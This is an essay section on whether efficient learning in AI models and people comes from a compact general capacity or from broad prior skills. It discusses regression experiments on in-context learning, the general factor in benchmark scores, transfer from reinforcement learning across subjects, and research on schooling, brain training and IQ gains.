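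In a simplified experiment, Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning needed training data with two properties (cited in Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). The data had to be bursty, meaning that the same items turn up several times close together, and it had to include rare classes. A plausible reason is that a model gets too little practice with a rare item to memorise it, but can predict it from an earlier appearance in the same input.

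This is hard to study in real language models because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a huge collection of text. Raventós and colleagues therefore chose a simple mathematical problem in which they could control how many tasks a model was trained on.

### From recalling tasks to a general method

In their experiment, a task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each example consists of eight random numbers and a total. The total is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus some random noise. The model receives up to 16 examples with the same hidden coefficients and has to predict each total from the examples before it.

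Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each model trained only on a fixed set of generated tasks and was tested on new ones. The largest sets had about a million tasks, but every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of sequences, about 128 million.

They compared the model with two ideal strategies. One is to recall the training tasks. It stores every list of coefficients from training and averages them, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples well. No strategy does better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the coefficients from the examples:

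w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here w is the list of estimated coefficients, X contains the numbers in the examples, y contains the totals, σ² measures the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term keeps the estimates small when there is little evidence. Ridge regression stores no training tasks and is the best possible method for new tasks of this type.

An invented example with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks had coefficients of −1, 0.5 and 2, and the new task has a coefficient of 1.5. The first example is the number 2 with a total of 3. With the noise level from the experiment (σ² = 0.25), ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 6/4.25, or about 1.41. Recall estimates almost exactly 2, because the training task with that coefficient fits the example best. More examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 1.5 but move the recall estimate even closer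 to 2.

The number of training tasks determined which strategy the model resembled.

| Number of training tasks | Performance on new tasks | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 | Poor, about the same as recall | Moves closer to recall |
| 1,024 to 16,384 | Better than recall | Moves away from ridge regression |
| 32,768 or more | About as good as ridge regression | Moves closer to ridge regression |

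Most surprisingly, the last column shows that further practice on the same tasks made the model better at new ones when the number of tasks was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Below the threshold, further practice made the model better at recalling the tasks it had seen, as one would expect. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they added practice through larger batches or longer training.

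Above the threshold, the model makes larger errors on the training tasks than recall would, even though training rewards smaller errors. One possible reason is that the model can't store so many tasks precisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by comparing the model with a version of recall that remembers each task only roughly, blurred by whatever amount gave the best results on new tasks. The model still did better, so imprecise memory is not the whole explanation.

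They suspect that something in training favours simpler solutions. As evidence, they report that weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold, although it also made the models less accurate. A smaller transformer also had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

As the tasks became more complicated, the threshold also rose much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. It was roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients, 33,000 with 16, and 66,000 with 32. Allowing only ten values for each coefficient would give 10⁸ possible tasks with 8 coefficients and 10³² with 32. The models therefore can't have succeeded by practising on nearly every possible task.

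### Whether the general method lasts

Below the threshold, a model can learn the general method and then lose it. The smaller transformer's predictions at first moved closer to those of ridge regression, then drifted back towards recall of the training tasks. With four times as many tasks, it took about twice as long to reach the turning point. Singh and colleagues drew attention to this fading in 2023, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes it as a shift from a generalizing predictor to a memorizing one when training goes on long enough. This probably happens because a single method serves every task, so a model practises it a lot early on, whereas it has to memorize each task separately.

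Researchers disagree about whether enough variety prevents the fading or only postpones it. Raventós and colleagues trained some models four times as long, and those above the threshold showed no sign of returning to recall. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measured how long models kept to a general method before memorising, using sequences generated by random processes called chains. The period grew steeply with the number of chains. On the fitted curve, it is about four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000, and by extrapolation it becomes infinite at about 7,000, though the paper presents this critical number as a hypothesis.

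*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds a different pattern in a mathematical model of documents about various topics. With enough topics, the general solution comes first but eventually gives way to a specialised one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics, and the amount of text needed to reach the switch is proportional to the number of topics multiplied by the vocabulary size. Trained transformers followed this prediction.

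These results may differ because the tasks do. Experiments can't easily settle the question, since a model that hasn't memorised its tasks by the end of a training run might still do so much later. Either way, more varied data helps a model keep the general method, while more data of the same kind can make a model below the threshold worse at new tasks.

### Where an ability comes from and what form it takes

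The regression models acquired their general method through broad practice, as the prior-skill view predicts. Yet the method is compact, since ridge regression requires only a short formula and the noise level, whereas recalling 32,768 tasks requires 262,144 stored coefficients. The prior-skill view can therefore be right about how an ability is acquired while the compact-capacity view is right about what form it takes.

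This makes some evidence for the prior-skill view weaker than it looks. A system may have needed a lot of training to become a quick learner without still relying on a large repertoire. The size of a network doesn't show which kind of method it uses either. The larger transformer had about 1.6 million weights by the usual estimate for its design, several times the number of coefficients in 32,768 tasks, yet it came to behave like ridge regression.

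Tests on familiar tasks can't identify the method either, and may even favour the wrong system, because recall produces smaller errors on those tasks. This is another reason a high score on puzzles similar to those in a model's training is hard to interpret.

However, ridge regression only partly fits the compact-capacity view, in which a capacity should work across domains with little domain knowledge. It assumes that the totals depend linearly on the numbers and that the coefficients follow a bell curve around zero. When Raventós and colleagues drew the coefficients from a differently shaped distribution, the transformer learned the best method for that distribution. Training had given it a short method adapted to one family of tasks, and the new tasks in the tests all came from that family.

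### Outside the training tasks

A harder test uses tasks from a region that training left out. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) did this with a similar regression problem. One can picture each task as an arrow from the centre of a globe to its surface. The experimenters trained transformers only on arrows ending within a cap, such as the area around the North Pole, and tested them on arrows ending elsewhere.

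An ideal Bayesian learner with this training can at best choose the arrow in the cap closest to the right one. Transformers trained on a small cap also failed outside it. But once the angle setting the cap's size reached about 45 degrees, transformers did better than the Bayesian learner on arrows outside the cap. With enough variety in training, they could also handle shorter arrows ending inside the globe, although every training arrow had reached the surface.

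This limits the Bayesian account of meta-learning. Ortega and colleagues assumed that training finds the best solution for the training tasks, which they called a very strong assumption. When training falls short of that solution, it can produce a method that works more widely.

Narrow training also had an advantage. With only a few examples, transformers trained on a small cap beat ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method, on tasks inside the cap. They had less to find out, like the learner that knows the rule is one of 1,000. Which of the two is the more efficient learner again depends on the choice of scope.

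*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) partly explains how variety helps. In its mathematical analysis, a model first learns the structure its tasks share and then learns what is distinctive about each one much more quickly. Variety also lets the model succeed on tasks that had zero probability in the training distribution, and experiments with GPT-2, an early language model design, gave similar results. But a model can benefit in this way only if the new tasks share some of the training tasks' common structure.

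An unfamiliar task can also be made of familiar parts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case separately from the easier one, in which only the instruction is unfamiliar. There, the instruction misleads the model by a fixed amount, while every example adds evidence for the right task. Suppose the instruction makes a wrong task look 1,000 times more likely than the right one, and each example doubles the odds in favour of the right one. Ten examples then cancel the instruction's effect, and twenty make the right task about 1,000 times more likely than the wrong one.

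When the task is new, Tong and colleagues' analysis requires a plan that divides it into subtasks the model knows from pre-training. A modest number of subtasks could combine to cover many tasks, as with the hand-written operations in the 2020 puzzle solvers. But the tasks the model could do would depend on the subtasks it already knew, as the prior-skill view predicts, and examples alone would not teach it a missing subtask.

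Evidence from realistic material is less encouraging than the regression results. *CL-bench* (2026) gave language models 500 contexts containing knowledge they could not have learned in pre-training, with 1,899 tasks that required them to apply it. The best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. This shows that a model with very broad training could still be bad at learning from its context. GPT-5.1 is older than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so its score doesn't describe the best current systems. Each task also has about 17 scoring criteria, so some of the failures may have been answers that were mostly right.

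## Does efficiency at one kind of task carry over to others?

On the compact-capacity view, a system that gets better at learning one kind of task should get better at learning the rest. On the prior-skill view, the benefit should shrink as the other tasks become less similar to the first. The most direct test would measure how quickly many systems learn many unrelated things and check whether the same systems are quick each time. Researchers have mostly used less direct evidence, comparing the skills models already have, training models on one subject and testing them on another, and studying how practice and schooling affect people.

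### A common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

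These correlations are strong enough that Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain the correlations. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for such correlations. The strongest of these typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

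The general factor, which reflects how closely scores on different tests go together, is often stronger in language models than in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and found that a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation. Krakauer found one that accounted for 90 percent, though he had only 19 models with scores on all five of his benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found three factors in 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

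A strong general factor can also coexist with large gaps in performance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found such a factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as images, and 0.99 when it also got a text description that added no information. The results of 11 human players did not differ significantly between images and text.

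All these studies measure what models can do, not how quickly they learned it, so the general factor could just reflect a broad repertoire. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "achievement" for this reason and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

### How budgets can produce a general factor

Suppose that training a model in mathematics does nothing for its skill at law, and vice versa. Three companies spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on training a model, and each divides its money equally between the two subjects. The model with the largest budget will come first in both subjects, and the model with the smallest will come last in both. The two rankings will be the same even though the models have no common mechanism for the two subjects.

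Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size has this effect in real data. He notes that size explained 25 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size.

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their newest models, so later studies have used release dates instead. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The table shows the results after researchers removed the part of each score that size or date could predict. The figures for Kearns come from Zhu's paper.

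| Study | What they removed | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Variation on the first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | Shared variation on the first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor got weaker each time but did not disappear. Zhu's estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Size and date also don't cover everything that could raise all of a model's scores together. Two companies that release models in the same month may differ in money, data and engineering talent. The factor that remains after these adjustments therefore does not necessarily reflect a single mechanism.

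Krakauer also removed the general factor and found an average correlation of −0.24 between benchmarks, which he interprets as a sign that the factor had been hiding specialised abilities. But noise alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because removing a factor that weights five benchmarks about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero. He found that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming. This pattern is harder to dismiss, but it rests on 19 models.

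Zhu tested whether a single score captures the differences between models by predicting each benchmark from the others. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a single average score predicted 77 percent of the variation, and three factors predicted 81 percent. This small advantage reversed when Zhu used decision trees, which made worse predictions overall. A single score therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all of them.

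Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The article finds some evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component of the scores, which is only borderline statistically significant and mainly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Models that score high on it are good at using computers to get work done but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit apparently did not extend to everything else.

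### Abilities that help each other grow

People don't differ in training budgets as much as AI companies do, but their general factor may not need a single cause either. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish all support one another, lakes that do well on one measure will tend to do well on the rest, although no single quantity makes a lake good. In their mutualism model, a person's abilities likewise start out unrelated and help each other to grow:

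dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others.

In an invented example with two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, both values of M are 0.5. Someone whose limits are both 10 ends up at 20 in each ability. If that person's vocabulary limit were 16 instead, vocabulary would reach 28 and reasoning would reach 24, even though the reasoning limit was still 10. Across many people whose two limits varied equally and were uncorrelated, the finished abilities would have a correlation of 0.8.

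Test scores alone may not be able to show whether abilities help one another or all depend on one general factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a model in which every ability helps every other equally implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a model in which one general factor influences every test equally.

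Mutualism differs from the budget explanation because the abilities help each other. It is therefore a version of the prior-skill view, and researchers can test it by following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about 18 months apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Cattell's investment hypothesis, in which fluid ability helps knowledge to grow, predicts only the second effect. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8 in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019).

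This is good evidence that knowledge and reasoning each predict later growth in the other. It is weaker evidence that one causes the other to grow, because a better school or a more stimulating home could explain both a large vocabulary and later gains in reasoning.

### Training on one subject, testing on another

Researchers can change a language model's training and see what else improves. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly applied reinforcement learning to small open models, and performance in some subjects improved after almost any training.

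*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six subjects and reports that training on other subjects made the model substantially better at mathematics, programming and science. The model improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when it trained on those subjects themselves. Within mathematics and programming, scores improved most readily on the easier tests. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small Qwen model. Training on any of four subjects made the model better at mathematics and somewhat better at science, but its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved when it trained on anything else.

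If reinforcement learning had strengthened a single general capacity, the model should have improved at logic and puzzles too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the model already had deep knowledge of mathematics, programming and science from pre-training, and that reinforcement learning in any subject brought it out. It cites earlier work in which even spurious rewards improved a model's mathematics. If so, how far a benefit seems to spread depends largely on what pre-training covered.

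*MARO* (2026) trained models on social interaction among several agents and found that they got better at mathematics and at following instructions. More complex social situations led to larger gains. If mathematics improves after nearly any training, its improvement here is weak evidence that the new skill is general, even though social interaction and mathematics may seem far apart. A gain on unfamiliar logic puzzles would be stronger evidence.

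Some apparent transfer is only a change in how a model presents its answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 13 to 55 percent after it learned to imitate examples, and to 65 percent after reinforcement learning. But the paper attributes the low original score largely to answers that weren't in the required format. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore a better estimate of transfer, and that transfer is from one kind of mathematics to another.

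*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on subjects such as science, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Gains in mathematics carried over to other areas in some models but not in others.

### New ability or easier access

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use what it already knows, it adds to neither the model's repertoire nor its capacity to learn. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

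Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5 percent of tries and another in 1 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80 percent of tries but never solves the second. With one try per problem, its average success rate rises from 3 to 40 percent. With 128 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 72 percent chance of solving the second, so it averages about 86 percent, while the trained model averages 50.

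Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The base models were not just guessing. The researchers read one base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in an easier set, and found a valid solution to 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, had made good reasoning more likely but had not added new kinds of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, did extend what it could solve.

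Other researchers disagree. *REASONING GYM* (2025) suggests that training in one area can create "entirely new reasoning capabilities". Its models trained on some tasks in a category improved on others in that category, by 6.3 percent in arithmetic and 11.7 percent in algebra. But Yue and colleagues would also expect higher accuracy if training made existing abilities more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that well-ordered training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues thought that larger-scale training or interaction with an environment might also do so.

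Whether an ability is new is partly a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries already has some ability to solve it, but someone who has only one try can't rely on it. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models with limited training, so their result can't show what the much larger training runs behind the leading models added. But it does suggest that much of what looked like newly learned reasoning in early reasoning models came from pre-training.

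ARC Prize claimed more broadly, in its paper on ARC-AGI-3, that models' reasoning remains tied to their knowledge of a domain. The experiments with logic and puzzles support this claim. The best evidence against it is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hidden games, since Astra could not have known each game's rules in advance. One can still defend the claim by treating unfamiliar puzzle games as one domain that Astra had practised, but if any group of tasks a model learns well counts as a domain it already knew, no result could contradict the claim.

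### Brain games, school and abstract puzzles

Psychologists have spent decades looking for training that makes people better at thinking in general. Simons and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, reviewed the studies that companies and supporters cite in favour of games for memory and attention. They found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in daily life.

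These results are evidence against the idea that practicing one skill strengthens a general capacity, but such a capacity may still exist and be unaffected by practice.

Schooling seems to have a larger effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They used only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter pupils to stay in school longer. For example, some compared people schooled before and after a government raised the leaving age, and others compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. Each extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the type of study.

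Schooling lasts much longer than brain training and covers much more, so the prior-skill view can easily explain why only schooling has a clear effect on test scores. However, pupils may score higher without becoming faster learners, because they may have learned particular skills that the tests use, such as arithmetic, vocabulary and working carefully under time pressure.

The rise in IQ scores over generations poses the same problem on a larger scale. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), James Flynn reported that young Dutch men tested for military service gained about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982 on a test based on Raven's Progressive Matrices. In Raven's test, people work out which piece completes an abstract pattern. Psychologists regard it as a standard measure of fluid intelligence because it requires little specific knowledge. Thirty years is too short for genetic change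 to explain the gain, so something about how people grew up must explain it.

Flynn did not believe that the younger men were that much more intelligent. He concluded that the tests measure abstract problem-solving, which has only a weak causal link to intelligence. If he was right, a broad change in upbringing can greatly raise scores on unfamiliar abstract puzzles without making people much quicker to learn other things. This closely parallels the doubt about models that master grid puzzles, except that the young men had probably never practised anything like the test.

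### Who expects what

Chollet is closer to the compact-capacity view, because he thinks that however many small programs a model has stored, it also needs a way to combine them into new ones. His version is moderate, since he thinks every learner needs priors.

Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they generalize dramatically worse than people. He gave the example of a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it fixes the second and brings back the first. He took human learning as proof that better generalization is possible, and said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them publicly.

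Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the strongest version of the compact-capacity view. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence exists, rather than just many unrelated special-purpose abilities. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects some system to eventually generalize well enough to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Both point out that people evolved to live in small groups of hunter-gatherers, yet reached the Moon. This example shows remarkable transfer, but the engineers who designed the rockets had spent years at school and could draw on centuries of physics, so it doesn't show how much of their ability came from a simple core.

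In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that people confuse learning capacity with competence. We use "intelligent" both for a child who can learn and for an expert who can already do the job. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a system that others can then use without any further learning. Drexler expects that developers could cover a very wide range of work with many specialised services and keep adding new ones. The collection could then become very capable even if efficiency at one kind of task hardly carried over to another.

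Others expect that sufficiently broad training can make one model general. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that even if algorithms stopped improving, the existing ones could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. Ning, who created the Witness games, makes a similar prediction about abstract tasks. Epoch AI also doubts that there is any limit in principle to how much developers can include in training, but adds that in the contingent world they would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. It suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not practised and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.
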